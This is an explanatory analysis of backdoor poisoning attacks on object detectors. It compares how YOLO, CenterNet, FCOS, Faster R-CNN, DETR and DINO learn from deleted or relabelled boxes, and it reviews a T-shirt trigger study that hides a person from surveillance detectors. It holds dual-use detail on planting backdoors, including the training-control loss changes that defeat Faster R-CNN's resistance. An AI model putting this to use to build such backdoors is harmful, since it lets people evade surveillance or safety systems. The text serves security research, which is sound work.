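# Backdoor susceptibility of one-stage, two-stage and transformer object detectors

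## Three kinds of object detector and what a backdoor in one does

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of the things in it, each with a box around it and a class name such as "person" or "stop sign". Surveillance cameras, driver-assistance systems and robots use object detectors. Nearly all current detectors are neural networks trained on large sets of photographs in which people have drawn and named the boxes by hand. Someone who tampers with the photographs, the labels or the training itself can plant a backdoor, which makes the detector miss or mislabel things when a particular pattern or object, called the trigger, is in view. The detector works normally the rest of the time.

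The trigger in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) is a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear on the front, bought from a Chinese online shop for about $3.50. In some of the test videos, the camera faces the entrance of an underground car park, as a surveillance camera would, and two or three people walk up the ramp towards it. The poisoned detector draws a box around everyone except the person in the blue shirt. Companions with the same bear on a red shirt still get boxes. In another clip, the group walks down the ramp facing away from the camera, so the bear is hidden, and the detector draws a box around the wearer of the blue shirt again.

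It is an open question whether some of the three main kinds of detector learn a backdoor like this more easily than others, and whether it lasts longer in some once an owner retrains the model on clean data. Published results are mixed. Ma and colleagues found Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, much harder to poison than three one-stage detectors. Three years earlier, in *BadDet*, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) had succeeded more often at hiding people from Faster R-CNN than from the one-stage YOLOv3. However, the two teams poisoned very different amounts of data and measured success differently.

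### From image to boxes

Every detection consists of four numbers that define the box, a class, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. In all three kinds of detector, a network called the backbone first turns the pixels into a much coarser grid of features, which are lists of numbers that describe each patch of the image. The detector uses these features to produce candidate predictions, usually far more than there are objects. A score threshold then removes low-scoring candidates; Chan and colleagues set it at 0.5 for their counts. Several candidates often land on the same object, so many detectors finish with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes neighbours that overlap it too much. The three kinds differ mostly in where the candidates come from.

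A one-stage detector predicts boxes and classes directly from the feature grid, in a single pass. In *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018), the network uses three grids of different resolutions and predicts three boxes for each grid cell. Each box starts as an anchor, a preset box of a fixed size that the network shifts and stretches to fit. The network also gives each box an "objectness" score, for whether anything is there, and one score per class. At the 416-pixel image size that Ma and colleagues used, this gives 10,647 candidates per image. YOLOv4 and YOLOv5 are later versions. Some one-stage detectors start from a grid of possible object centres instead of anchors, as Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) point out in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*. Ma and colleagues chose CenterNet as their anchor-free example. FCOS, short for "fully convolutional one-stage", is the other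 one-stage model that recurs in backdoor experiments.

A two-stage detector first finds regions that might contain objects, then classifies them. The standard example is Faster R-CNN (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015). A small network slides over the feature grid and scores nine anchors at every position, three sizes in three shapes, for whether they contain an object of any class. An image of 1000 by 600 pixels has roughly 20,000 anchors, which duplicate removal cuts to about 2,000 region proposals. At test time the system needs only the best 300 or so. The second stage takes the features inside each proposal, assigns a class or "background", and tightens the box. The detector can therefore miss an object either because no proposal covers it or because the second stage classifies the proposal that does as background.

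Transformer detectors drop most of this machinery. DETR, by Carion and colleagues, was the first of them to match Faster R-CNN. It adds a transformer after the backbone. A transformer is a type of network that relates every position in its input to every other. Its last part, the decoder, receives a fixed set of object queries, which are learned vectors that each gather information from the whole image and output either one box with a class or "no object". *MDETR* (2021) likens them to slots that the model fills, and their number limits how many objects the detector can find at once. DETR has 100 queries for COCO, according to the review *Object Detection with Transformers* (2023). COCO is a standard collection of everyday photographs with 80 classes, and its average image holds about seven objects, so most queries output "no object". Training pairs each labelled object with exactly one query,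 which discourages duplicates, and DETR uses neither anchors nor non-maximum suppression.

DINO, a successor to DETR that appears more often in the backdoor literature, fits less neatly into these three categories. In *DINO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) gave every query an anchor box that the decoder refines layer by layer, and they took the starting anchors from the most promising positions in the image. They note that this treatment of queries links DETR-like models to the older two-stage ones. So if DINO and Faster R-CNN respond differently to the same poison, the mere presence of a proposal-like step is a poor explanation.

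### What the attacker changes

Chan and colleagues describe planting a backdoor in two steps. The attacker takes a share of the training images, adds the trigger to them and alters their labels; the user then trains a detector on the whole set in the ordinary way. For a digital trigger the first step is a simple blend,

x_poisoned = α · x_trigger + (1 − α) · x,

where x is the original image and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the trigger shows. The T-shirt study needed no blending, because volunteers wore the trigger in front of a camera.

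The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker altered. Ma and colleagues used a rate of about 3%, and Chan and colleagues used 20% for the attack that makes people vanish. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) compared several published attacks and found that some researchers count poisoned images and others count poisoned objects, which makes rates hard to compare. In a dataset of 1,000 images with seven objects each, a 10% rate by image, with one triggered object per poisoned image, means 100 triggered objects out of 7,000, while a 10% rate by object means 700.

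Chan and colleagues set out four attack goals, two of which matter for comparing detectors. A disappearance attack makes the detector miss an object that carries the trigger. The attacker trains this behaviour by deleting the object's box from the label. A misclassification attack keeps the box but changes the class name, so the detector learns to give triggered objects a class the attacker chose. Dunnett and colleagues observe that the two attacks are similar. Most detectors treat background as a class, so a disappearance attack is a misclassification attack with background as the target.

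How much the attacker controls matters at least as much as the goal. In a poisoning-only attack, the attacker can alter some training images or labels but not the training procedure. This is realistic because companies outsource the tedious work of drawing boxes. As Ma and colleagues note, checking the boxes is laborious when every image holds many objects, and a few missing boxes look like ordinary sloppiness. In a training-control attack, the attacker also runs the training, for instance as a contractor or as the publisher of a ready-made model, and can rewrite the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. Dunnett and colleagues argue that this stronger assumption is reasonable because much training happens on outside services or starts from downloaded weights.

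A poisoning-only experiment measures what a detector learns from bad labels during its normal training. An attacker who controls training can directly counteract whatever in the design resists the backdoor, so a success rate near 100% in that setting is weak evidence of how susceptible that kind of detector is under its usual training.

People can also hide from detectors without any backdoor. In an experiment that *TransCAB* (2022) recounts, a person disappears by holding up a piece of cardboard with a printed pattern, an adversarial patch. The makers of *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) printed such patterns on T-shirts and evaded YOLOv2 indoors and outdoors. These attacks leave the model alone. The attacker runs an optimisation against an already trained detector, and the pattern is whatever the calculation produces. Ma and colleagues argue that this ties the patch to one model, tends to make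 it conspicuous, and weakens it when the wearer moves or the angle changes. (The shirts in *3D Invisible Cloak* supposedly pass for normal clothing, so conspicuousness may be the weakest of the three complaints.)

In a backdoor attack, the attacker chooses a trigger object, and the detector learns to respond to it during training. The trigger has little effect on a clean detector. When Chan and colleagues tested theirs on models trained on untouched data, fewer than 5% of the objects vanished from the detections. The response can also be specific. In *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022), an earlier preprint on the same T-shirt attack, five students wear the shirt in different colours and take turns with the blue one, and the detector misses whoever is wearing blue.

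### Counting a success

Researchers judge whether a predicted box is in the right place by its overlap with the true box, or IoU, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. If a person's true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and the detector draws a box of the same size 40 pixels to the side, the boxes share 60 × 200 = 12,000 pixels and together cover 28,000, an overlap of 0.43. This counts as a miss under the usual cut-off of 0.5, although a viewer would say the detector had found the person.

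If an attacker puts the trigger on ten stop signs to make the detector label them "speed limit", the detector might draw a well-placed "speed limit" box on nine of them. On four of those nine it also draws a "stop" box, and the tenth sign gets only a "stop" box. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered objects on which the attack has its intended effect, is 90%. The true detection rate (TDR), the share still detected under their real class, is 50%. Dunnett and colleagues introduced TDR for such cases because a car that receives both labels may still stop. For a disappearance attack, TDR adds no information because it is always 100% minus ASR. If seven of ten triggered pedestrians have no "person" box, ASR is 70% and TDR is 30%.

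The same ten signs, without the trigger, serve to measure clean accuracy. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects it finds. Lowering the score threshold step by step produces a curve of precision against recall, and the area under that curve is the average precision for the class. If the detector finds all ten signs and draws no stray boxes, average precision is 100%. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean over all classes. A backdoor should barely change mAP on images without a trigger, because a larger change would reveal it. Chan and colleagues compute mAP at an overlap cut-off of 0.5, while Dunnett and colleagues average over cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95, which is stricter, so their figures are not directly comparable.

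Studies also measure ASR differently. Dunnett and colleagues test each object separately, in its own copy of the image. Ma and colleagues count video frames, so an eleven-second clip at 60 frames per second gives about 660 near-identical trials. A rate of 100% on such a clip covers only one person walking up one ramp. The score threshold matters less than one might expect, at least in the disappearance attack of Chan and colleagues. The boxes that vanished had an average score above 0.75 without the trigger and below 0.22 with it, which is well under the 0.5 threshold.

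Some authors skip ASR and report how far mAP falls on images full of triggers. This can mislead badly. Imagine ten triggered pedestrians whom the detector finds correctly, while it also draws ten phantom boxes beside them with higher scores. Precision can then never exceed one half, and average precision for the class drops from 100% to 50% at best. Nobody has disappeared. Dunnett and colleagues found this happening in practice with UBA, an earlier attack that teaches disappearance by shrinking the triggered object's box to zero width and height. On COCO they measured:

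| Detector | mAP without backdoor, clean images | mAP after UBA, triggered images | ASR of UBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 39.2 | 4.89 | 28.65% |
| Faster R-CNN | 37.0 | 3.75 | 44.35% |
| DINO | 50.4 | 0.19 | 97.88% |

The attack succeeded on all three detectors as measured by mAP, but only DINO stopped detecting the triggered objects. FCOS still drew a correct box around more than 70% of them, and Faster R-CNN around more than half. Those two detectors' mAP collapsed largely because of duplicate detections and phantom boxes, which the zero-size labels probably caused.

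mAP can also understate a backdoor's effect. Chan and colleagues backdoored Faster R-CNN on COCO to make only people vanish. With the trigger present, average precision for "person" fell from 56.8 to 11.2, and the attack success rate was 80%. Because "person" is one of 80 classes, mAP fell only from 36.9 to 36.1.

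## How a poisoned label becomes a training signal in each kind of detector

Deleting a person's box from a label trains a detector to ignore that person only indirectly, because training treats whatever lies outside the remaining boxes as background. How strongly this affects the network depends on the detector's label assignment, the rule that decides which predictions are matched to each labelled object and which count as background.

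Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, write the rule as a function π. If prediction j answers for labelled object i, then π(j) = i. If it counts as background, π(j) = 0. The loss has two parts,

L = L_loc + L_cls,

where L_loc measures how far each matched prediction's box lies from the labelled box, and L_cls measures the error in the class scores, including those of background predictions.

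To make a triggered person disappear, the attacker deletes the person's box. Every prediction that would have been assigned to that person then gets π(j) = 0 and becomes a background example, with background as its target instead of "person". To cause misclassification, the attacker keeps the box but gives it a false class. The same predictions are still assigned to the person, so they remain positive examples, but their target is the wrong class. Background examples far outnumber positive ones, so most detectors limit their influence on training, which can also weaken the training signal from a deleted box.

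An annotator who accidentally overlooks a person creates the same target as case (a). Missing boxes are common enough to have their own literature, such as *Semi-Supervised Object Detection with Sparsely Annotated Dataset* (2020). In the poisoned data, however, the missing boxes coincide with a visible trigger, and a detector can lower its loss on the poisoned images without raising it on the clean ones only if it responds to that trigger.

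This comparison of the rules uses an imaginary photograph of two people side by side, one of whom wears the trigger. When the image measures 416 by 416 pixels, each person fills a box 100 pixels wide and 200 tall. The person without the trigger is always labelled correctly. The triggered person has no box in case (a) and a box with the class "bicycle" in case (b). The counts below are illustrations worked out from the published rules for this one image.

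### One-stage detectors

At this image size, YOLOv3's three grids are 13, 26 and 52 cells wide, according to *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024), a review of YOLO detectors in agriculture. Redmon and Farhadi treat the 10,647 anchors on these grids in three ways. The anchor that overlaps a labelled box most gets an objectness target of 1 and is the only one trained to predict the box and class. Other anchors that overlap the box by more than 0.5 incur no loss, though the implementation uses a threshold of 0.7, according to *Car Detection using Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018). All remaining anchors get an objectness target of 0.

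Of YOLOv3's nine anchor shapes, only the one of 156 by 198 pixels can overlap the triggered person by more than 0.5. If his centre falls on the centre of a cell in the coarsest grid, the anchor of that shape there overlaps his box by 0.64, and those one cell to the left and right overlap it by 0.60. With a correct label, the central anchor is positive and the other two are exempt. Without the label, all three have the target "no object". The thousands of anchors that are too small or in the wrong place have that target with or without the label.

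Only three of the 10,647 targets change, but they belong to the anchors that normally respond to a person of this size in this place. Suppose the network already detects people well and gives each of the three an objectness of 0.95. With a target of 0, each has a loss of −log(1 − 0.95), or about 3.0. An easy background anchor with an objectness of 0.001 has a loss of about 0.001, so the other ten thousand add up to roughly 10. The triggered person would then account for almost half of the objectness loss in the whole image. YOLOv3 does little to dampen this effect. Redmon and Farhadi train on full images without selecting particular background examples. They also tried focal loss, which gives less weight to easy background, but dropped it because it lowered mAP by about 2 points.

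In case (b), the central anchor keeps its objectness target of 1 and its correct box. YOLOv3 scores each class separately, and the class targets become 1 for "bicycle" and 0 for every other class. The two neighbouring anchors still incur no loss, so this image does not directly train them to stop predicting "person". They may switch to "bicycle" too, because the network applies the same weights at every grid position. If they don't, the detector outputs two boxes for the triggered person, one labelled "person" and one labelled "bicycle".

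YOLOv5 assigns more positive anchors to each box. In its published code, an anchor qualifies if its width and height are each within a factor of four of the labelled box's. Each qualifying anchor then counts as positive in up to three neighbouring cells. With the default anchors, the same nine as in YOLOv3, five shapes qualify for our person, which makes up to 15 positive predictions instead of one. YOLOv5 has no exempt zone for the objectness score. Deleting the box turns all of these predictions into "no object" examples, and changing its class gives them all the false class as their target.

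FCOS has no anchors. Each location on its feature grids predicts a class and the distances from that location to the four sides of a box. *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection* (2020) gives the rule: a location is positive if it falls inside any labelled box, and where boxes overlap, the smallest box wins. On a grid with one location every 16 pixels, the triggered person's box contains about 78 locations. Deleting the box makes them all background, except those that also lie inside the companion's box, which go to the companion. So an unlabelled person in a crowd sends a weaker signal than one standing alone. (Later versions of FCOS count only locations near the centre of a box as positive, which lowers the 78 considerably.)

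*Semi-Supervised Object Detection with Sparsely Annotated Dataset* writes the FCOS loss as

L = (1/N) Σ L_cls(a_p, c_p) + (1/N) Σ [c_p > 0] L_reg(m_p, m̂_p),

where p runs over all locations, a_p holds the class scores at p, c_p is the class label there (0 for background), and m_p and m̂_p are the true and predicted distances. The bracket equals 1 for positive locations and 0 for background. A deleted box therefore contributes nothing to the box term and changes about 78 entries in the class term, and every one of them counts on every pass.

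The class term uses focal loss. For a background location with a class score p, ordinary cross-entropy is −log(1 − p), and focal loss multiplies this by p², with the usual exponent of 2. This removes almost all the loss from a score of 0.001 on empty pavement, while a score of 0.95 on a triggered person without a box keeps 90% of its loss. Focal loss therefore concentrates training on the locations that the attacker has mislabelled. But by the time the score has fallen to 0.3, the gradient pushing it towards zero is only about a quarter as strong as it would be under plain cross-entropy.

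The way FCOS combines its scores may make this worse for the attacker. *Object discovery and representation networks* (2022) describes a version in which the final score is the square root of the product of the class score and a quality score for the box. If poisoning cut a person's class score from 0.9 to 0.3 and the quality score was 0.9, the final score would be √0.27, or 0.52. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would still draw a box around that person.

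CenterNet looks for the centres of objects. It produces one heat map per class at a quarter of the image's resolution, so a 512-pixel input gives 128 by 128 cells per class, and each peak in a map is a detection. *Objects as Points* (2019), which introduced this design, does without non-maximum suppression of boxes. The target map has a smooth bump, a Gaussian, at each labelled centre, as *From Points to Multi-Object 3D Reconstruction* (2020) explains, and it covers only the annotated objects. At the exact centre the target is 1. Everywhere else the loss is

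−(1 − Y)⁴ · Ŷ² · log(1 − Ŷ),

where Y is the height of the bump and Ŷ the predicted score. Close to a labelled centre, where Y is 0.8, the first factor is 0.0016, so the loss all but ignores high scores there. Without the bump the factor is 1, and the same cell counts 625 times as much. A deleted box thus turns a small protected patch into ordinary background at full weight.

In case (b) the bump moves from the "person" map to the "bicycle" map, leaving the "person" map exactly as it would be after a deletion. For CenterNet, misclassification amounts to a disappearance in one map and an appearance in another, so the detector should not keep predicting the old class. Two detectors from 2019 share the name CenterNet. Ma and colleagues cite the one that detects corners as well as centres, but their 512-pixel input and ResNet backbone seem to fit the other, *Objects as Points*, better.

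### The two-stage detector

Faster R-CNN assigns labels twice and draws a random sample each time. In the first stage, the proposal network, Ren and colleagues count an anchor as positive if it overlaps a labelled box by more than 0.7, or if it overlaps a labelled box more than any other anchor does. Any other anchor is negative if its overlap with every labelled box is below 0.3, and the rest do not contribute to the loss. Because negatives would otherwise dominate, they compute the loss on 256 randomly drawn anchors per image. Up to 128 of these are positive, and negatives fill the remaining places.

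Ma and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on images of 600 by 600 pixels. The feature grid is then 38 cells wide, and with nine anchors per cell there are 38 × 38 × 9 = 12,996 anchors, or about 13,000. The triggered person now measures 144 by 288 pixels, and about 60 anchors overlap his true box by more than half. Without a label they are all negatives. A sample of 256 contains on average

60 × 256 / 13,000 ≈ 1.2

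of them, and in roughly three passes out of ten it contains none. YOLOv3 uses every anchor on him in every pass.

The figure of 1.2 depends heavily on what counts as "on the person". About 470 anchors overlap his true box by at least 0.3, and these are all the anchors that the deletion adds to the pool of negatives. Each sample would include about nine of them. Ren and colleagues also discard anchors that cross the edge of the image, which in their example reduces 20,000 anchors to about 6,000. A similar cut here would leave about 3,900, and each sample would then include about four of the 60 anchors instead of one.

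According to Ma and colleagues, Faster R-CNN resists their poisoned labels because of this random choice of background samples. I suspect sampling alone doesn't fully explain the resistance.

Uniform sampling drops all background anchors at the same rate, so the triggered person's share of the background loss stays the same on average. Over 100 passes through the data, his 60 anchors would still be sampled about 120 times. Sampling does change the balance between background and positive anchors. Two people rarely supply 128 positives, so nearly every positive anchor is sampled, compared with about 2% of background anchors. The companion in this image doesn't reach an overlap of 0.7 with any anchor and has only one positive anchor, while a person who matches an anchor's shape exactly would have 17. Each pass therefore includes between 1 and 17 examples of an ordinary person as an object and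 about one example of the triggered person as background. In YOLOv3 the corresponding ratio is one to three.

The second stage samples again, this time from the crops inside the region proposals. Ren and colleagues take this stage from *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015), which samples 64 crops per image. A quarter of them overlap a labelled box by at least 0.5 and carry that box's class. The rest serve as background and are drawn from crops whose greatest overlap with any labelled box is between 0.1 and 0.5. Girshick describes the lower bound as a rough way of favouring difficult examples, since a crop that touches an object is harder to reject than one of empty sky.

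This bound can exclude an unlabelled person from the second stage's training. Suppose a crop fits the triggered person exactly. At the 416-pixel scale, its overlap with the companion's box reaches 0.1 only if the two people's boxes share at least 18 of their 100 pixels of width. If he stands further away, the crop overlaps every labelled box by less than 0.1 and never becomes a background example. The second stage is then not trained directly to classify him as background, and if the proposal network still proposes him, the second stage will probably classify him as a person.

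Implementations select background crops differently. torchvision, the library that supplies PyTorch's standard detectors, sets no lower bound on overlap by default, so any crop with an overlap below 0.5 can serve as background. It also samples 512 crops per image, which gives a background proposal roughly a one-in-five chance of being selected. Two teams could therefore report different results for "Faster R-CNN" under a deletion attack because of a single default setting.

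The detector learns the false label much more easily in case (b). The proposal network ignores classes, so it is still trained to propose the triggered person. In the second stage, his crops are positive examples, which are scarce. If he and the companion share the 16 positive places equally, about eight crops per pass train the classifier on the false class. A softmax makes each crop's class scores add up to 1, so raising "bicycle" lowers the other scores. Separate crops of the same person can still produce duplicates, because Girshick removes overlapping boxes for each class independently, which means a "person" box does not delete a "bicycle" box.

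### Transformer detectors

The detectors so far can let several predictions answer for one object, which is called one-to-many matching. YOLOv3 and CenterNet are partial exceptions, with one positive anchor or cell per object and a tolerant zone around it. DETR uses strict one-to-one matching. Carion and colleagues compute a cost for every pairing of a labelled object with a query's prediction:

cost = −(predicted probability of the labelled class) + (box error).

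The Hungarian algorithm then finds the set of pairs with the lowest total cost. Each unmatched query gets the target "no object".

Suppose one query sits on the triggered person and another on the companion, each with a "person" probability of 0.9 and a box error of 0.2. Pairing either query with its own person has a matching cost of −0.7. Pairing it with the other person might give a box error of 3 and a cost of 2.1, so the algorithm pairs each query with its own person. If the triggered person's box is missing from the labels, his query has no partner and gets the target "no object", like the 98 others. If he is instead labeled "bicycle" and his query gives that class a probability of 0.01, the cost of pairing them is 0.19. This is still far below the cost for any query elsewhere in the image, so the algorithm pairs the same query with him, and the query learns the false class.

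DETR weights the two cases very differently. Carion and colleagues divide the class loss of "no object" targets by 10 to offset their number, and they compare this to Faster R-CNN's subsampling. If the query on the unlabelled person gives "no object" a probability of 0.05, its loss is 3.0 before the division and 0.3 after it. If the target is instead a false class to which the query gives a probability of 0.01, the loss is −log(0.01), about 4.6, at full weight. The loss in case (b) is therefore about fifteen times that in case (a). The signal in case (a) is still substantial. If the 98 empty queries each give "no object" a probability of 0.99, together they contribute about 0.1, a third of the loss from the one query on the triggered person. DETR also repeats the matching and the loss after every decoder layer, so both kinds of poisoned label affect training several times per pass.

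One-to-one matching should also discourage duplicates in case (b). If two queries detect the triggered person, only one can be matched to his "bicycle" label. The other gets the target "no object", which pushes its "person" score down. YOLOv3 would apply no loss to a neighbouring anchor in the same situation.

DINO keeps one-to-one matching but uses focal loss for the classes, as *Hausdorff Distance Matching with Adaptive Query Denoising for Rotated Detection Transformer* (2023) notes. Dunnett and colleagues group it with FCOS and YOLO as a detector that scores each class independently. If a query confidently detects an unlabelled person, the detection counts as an error that focal loss emphasises, and DETR's fixed division of the loss by 10 does not reduce it.

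DINO adds two more routes for a label to reach the network. During training, its decoder also receives several groups of denoising queries, which are distorted copies of the labelled boxes and classes. Each group contains two copies of every labelled object. The network is trained to recover the original box and class from the mildly distorted copy, and to predict "no object" for the more strongly distorted one. These queries skip the matching step because their targets are known in advance.

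A deleted box produces no denoising queries, so only the ordinary queries train the model on the triggered person. A false class produces a pair of denoising queries in every group, and the mildly distorted one in each pair must output "bicycle" at his position. Five groups would add five such queries to the one matched query. These may contribute less to learning the trigger than their number suggests, because the input to a denoising query already includes a label, often "bicycle", which the decoder can partly copy without looking for the trigger in the image.

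The other route is the choice of starting boxes. The candidates come from the encoder, the part of the transformer that processes the image before the decoder, and they train against the same labels. Deleting a box therefore lowers the score of the triggered person's position here too, and if the score falls far enough, no query starts from that position. Unlike in Faster R-CNN's proposal stage, random sampling can't leave the position out of the loss.

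### What the rules predict

None of these counts measures an attack. They yield hypotheses about poisoning-only attacks:

| Detector | Positive predictions for the labelled person | Deleted box (a) | False class (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 1 anchor | Learns readily | Learns, but the real class may survive on neighbouring anchors |
| YOLOv5 | Up to 15 anchors | Learns readily | Learns, with fewer survivors |
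| FCOS | About 78 locations | Learns, but middling scores may keep the box visible | Learns, with the same risk for the real class |
| CenterNet | 1 heat-map cell | Learns readily | Learns, and the real class fades |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 anchor, about 8 crops | Weak or erratic | Learns readily |
| DETR | 1 query | Weaker than (b) | Learns, with few duplicates |
| DINO | 1 query plus denoising copies | Learns readily | Learns, with few duplicates |

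The clearest prediction is that Faster R-CNN should resist deleted boxes far more than false classes. If it resists both, or neither, sampling is not the main reason for its behaviour. However, Chan and colleagues did hide most triggered people from Faster R-CNN at their much higher poisoning rate. Sampling can weaken the training signal from a deleted box, but enough repetitions seem to make up for it. A cleaner test would keep the poisoned images fixed and change only the number of sampled anchors or the lower bound for background crops.

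The predictions for DETR and DINO are based on one-to-one matching and the loss, neither of which requires a transformer. *End-to-End Object Detection with Fully Convolutional Network* (2020) describes an anchor-free one-stage detector that has no transformer but also assigns one prediction to each object. If matching accounts for how DINO responds to poison, that convolutional detector should respond similarly. If it behaves like FCOS instead, the explanation is more likely attention, which a transformer's queries use to gather information from the image.

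## The T-shirt experiments: why YOLO learned to ignore a person and Faster R-CNN did not

The claim that two-stage detectors resist backdoors that delete boxes rests mainly on the T-shirt study by Ma and colleagues. They trained four detectors on the same poisoned photographs, then filmed people in the blue bear shirt to see which detectors failed to detect them. A preprint appeared in 2022, and the final paper, published at the computer security conference ASIA CCS in 2025, has the same measurements but a more cautious conclusion.

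### The poisoned photographs

To make the training images, the team filmed three volunteers indoors and outdoors. Some wore the blue shirt, and others wore the same design in black or yellow. The team cut the videos into 502 stills. One student drew a box around everyone except the person in blue, and a second student checked the boxes.

The black and yellow shirts probably matter as much as the missing boxes. People wearing them keep their boxes, so a detector that learned to ignore anyone with a bear on their shirt would fail to detect them. To fit all the images, it has to respond to the colour and the bear together.

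The team mixed the staged images into 14,041 ordinary photographs from PASCAL VOC, a public collection with 20 classes. That makes the poisoning rate about 3.5% by image, which the team rounded to 3%. They then added 50 more staged images, taken in poor light or from further away.

Adding those 50 images to the original 502 raised the average share of frames in which YOLOv3 missed the wearer from 85.88% to 97.88%. On one clip from a basketball court, the rate rose from 58% to 100%. So YOLOv3 also learned the backdoor unevenly at first, and the backdoor failed mostly in indoor or distant scenes that the first batch of images covered poorly.

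### Results on video

For the main test, Ma and colleagues shot 17 clips on an iPhone, each in a single take of 6 to 22 seconds. The clips vary in distance (up to 10 metres), angle, light and number of people. None of the wearers appear in the training images. The team left one clip out of the averages because the wearer walks away from the camera with the bear out of sight. The table gives the share of frames in which no box overlapped the wearer by at least 0.5. The averages by setting for Faster R-CNN and the overall average for YOLOv4 are calculated from the paper's figures for individual clips.

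| Setting (number of clips) | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | CenterNet | Faster R-CNN, poisoning only | Faster R-CNN, training control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors, 1–2 m (3) | 90.5% | 94.7% | 100% | 4.0% | 89.2% |
| Corridor, backlit (1) | 98.1% | 100% | 91.4% | 1.6% | 98.7% |
| Rotating camera (1) | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 3.8% | 97.4% |
| Open outdoors (5) | 99.3% | 99.4% | 98.4% | 5.3% | 95.0% |
| Car-park ramp (3) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58.4% | 100% |
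| Basketball court, over 10 people (3) | 100% | 99.1% | 100% | 3.0% | 88.5% |
| All 16 clips | 97.9% | 98.6% | 99.0% | 14.3% | 94.0% |

The three one-stage detectors missed the wearer in almost every frame. The attack's lowest success rate was 82.87%, for YOLOv3 on an indoor clip in which the wearer turns in a full circle. The team also filmed two clips in a crowded underground canteen, where the bystanders did not know about the experiment. All three detectors missed the wearer in every frame there, but the conditions made the attack easier because the wearer was within 4 metres of the camera and almost facing it.

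Faster R-CNN, trained on the same poisoned data, missed the wearer in 14.26% of frames on average. Two car-park clips, with miss rates of 89.16% and 80.75%, account for most of that figure. Without them, the average is about 4%.

Those two clips are the most puzzling result in the study. A third clip from the same ramp has the same recorded conditions as the one at 80.75%: two people facing the camera, light that changes from dark to bright, and a distance of up to 8 metres. Yet Faster R-CNN missed the wearer in only 5.21% of its frames, so the difference must come from something the team did not record. Perhaps Faster R-CNN had learned a weak backdoor that showed up in certain footage. It may also have struggled to find people on a dim ramp. Running a clean Faster R-CNN on the same clips would have settled this, but the paper reports no such test. There is slight evidence against the second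 explanation from the experiments on one-stage detectors, where a backdoored detector lost the wearer in just 5 of 661 frames of the clip in which people walk down the ramp.

In the rotating-camera clip, the camera starts behind the wearer, where the bear is hidden. Ma and colleagues report that their detectors find the wearer when the bear is out of sight, yet they give the attack a 100% success rate against YOLOv3 and CenterNet on that clip. Both results can be right only if the team left out the frames without a visible bear, although the paper defines the rate over all tested frames. If the team counted the same frames for every detector, this discrepancy is far too small to explain the gap between 4% and 98%.

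Accuracy on clean images barely changed. On VOC test photographs, mAP at an overlap of 0.5 went from 86.19 to 86.14 for YOLOv3, from 85.15 to 86.29 for YOLOv4 and from 76.50 to 76.53 for CenterNet. Average precision for the "person" class, where damage would be most expected, changed by less than one point in each detector. Some other classes changed more, and CenterNet's score for potted plants fell by almost 5 points, but changes of that size went in both directions. An owner who checked only accuracy on ordinary photographs would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

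### Colour, pattern or both

A detector that ignored everyone in blue, or everyone with a bear, would score just as well on the clips above, so the team tried other shirts. The one-stage detectors still found people wearing the bear on red or grey, colours missing from the training images. When a student wore the blue shirt back to front, CenterNet still missed the student.

The backdoor was less specific to the shirt's pattern than to its colour. The team bought three blue shirts with other designs and filmed a short clip of each. The detector missed the wearer in 0.42%, 14.5% and 0% of the frames. Ma and colleagues blame the 14.5% on the training images, which included the bear on other colours but no other design on blue. They expect that adding images of other designs on blue would fix the problem, which sounds right, but they did not test it. The backdoor in these detectors is therefore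 fairly specific, but they could occasionally miss a bystander wearing a different blue shirt.

### The authors' explanation and their remedy

*Dangerous Cloak* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022) attributes Faster R-CNN's resistance to random sampling in its proposal network, which seldom picks the person without a bounding box as a background example.

If that is correct, an attacker who controls training can undo the resistance by making sure that the wearer always comes up in training. To do this, the team made the proposal network count the anchors on the wearer as background, including those that would normally be positive examples. They also added a feature loss, a training term that pushes the backbone to produce the same features for the wearer as for a blank patch in the same place.

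With both changes and the same small number of poisoned images, Faster R-CNN missed the wearer in 94% of frames on average and in every frame of the two canteen clips. The lowest miss rate on any clip was 83.11%. Clean mAP was 79.81 without the backdoor and 79.78 with it. So choosing Faster R-CNN gives an owner little protection against a contractor who trains the model or a stranger who publishes it. The paper gives no results for other shirts on this version of Faster R-CNN, so we don't know how specific the backdoor is, or whether the detector would also miss people in red bear shirts.

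### Does random sampling explain the resistance?

The jump from 14% to 94% is consistent with the sampling explanation but doesn't confirm it, because Ma and colleagues forced the wearer into the sample and added the feature loss together, and never tested either change alone. The feature loss could have caused the whole increase. If the backbone produces the same features for a person as for a blank patch, neither stage can detect the person, however the proposal network samples.

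The two Faster R-CNN runs may have differed in other ways too. The paper states that the poisoning-only run followed the same settings as the one-stage detectors, and YOLO trained for 50 epochs (passes through the data) with all layers free to change. For the remedy, the paper gives 100 epochs. Taken literally, this means the Faster R-CNN that learned the backdoor trained on the poisoned images for about twice as long as the one that didn't. The remedy also used batches made up entirely of poisoned or entirely of clean images, which the paper doesn't mention for the poisoning-only run. Such batches could matter because an update computed from eight poisoned images has no clean images to offset it.

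The comparison between detectors has similar gaps. The two YOLO models started from weights trained to detect objects on COCO, which includes people. CenterNet started from a backbone trained only to classify images, and it trained for 150 epochs with no layers frozen. The backdoor worked in about 98% of frames or more with both kinds of starting weights, so I doubt that pretraining explains much. The paper doesn't say what starting weights Faster R-CNN used. It also reports one trained model per detector, with no repeat runs to show how much the success rate varies by chance.

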